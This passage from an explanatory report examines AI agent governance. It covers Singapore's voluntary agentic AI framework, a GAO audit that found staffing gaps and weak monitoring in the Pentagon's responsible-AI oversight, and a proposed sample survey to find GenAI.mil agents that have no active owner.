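Singapore has taken a lighter approach with its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. It recommends that organisations extend identity management to agents, partly to "establish who holds accountability for each agent" (quoted in Bengio et al.). This applies to a refund agent as well as one that ranks applicants, so it covers more office agents than the EU's high-risk rules do. But an organisation that ignores the framework faces no fine under it, and a customer can't sue for a breach.

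### The audit at the Pentagon

The Pentagon has also divided responsibility between a central office and the people who run individual projects. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, assessed this arrangement in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. According to the report, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer sets policy and guidance for responsible AI, while the military services and defence agencies put these into practice and supply the staff.

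The auditors surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects. Three didn't know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, KJZZ reported, and four said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Those principles encourage monitoring, but they come from a memo and aren't binding.

The audit covered AI projects such as automatic target recognition, not the agents that staff build on GenAI.mil, though its cases included some "agentic AI". The department reported 378 AI uses in February, a month before it gave staff the agent builder. Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate for all 378. Even if the auditors had chosen them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Some projects were at an early stage, so "don't know" may sometimes have meant that nobody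 had decided yet.

The findings about the central office are firmer, because they don't depend on a sample. Seven of the Responsible AI Division's ten posts were vacant, and officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill them during a restructuring. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. The council set up for the different parts of the department to solve problems together didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting out its members' duties. At a hearing in May 2025, a congressman complained that the department often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

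ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed to write a charter and address staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the report came out. Two of GAO's earlier recommendations also remain open, which is more telling. One was to define which organisations handle which AI collaboration duties, and the other was to put someone in charge of identifying the department's AI workforce, with a timetable.

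Formal projects like these usually have a budget, a manager and a file. An agent on GenAI.mil may have only the analyst who built it, and she may have moved to another base. The department could find out how often that happens by choosing 300 agents at random and asking each recorded owner whether they still work with the agent, who else uses it, and who would switch it off outside working hours. The answers would estimate the share of agents without an active owner to within about six percentage points.
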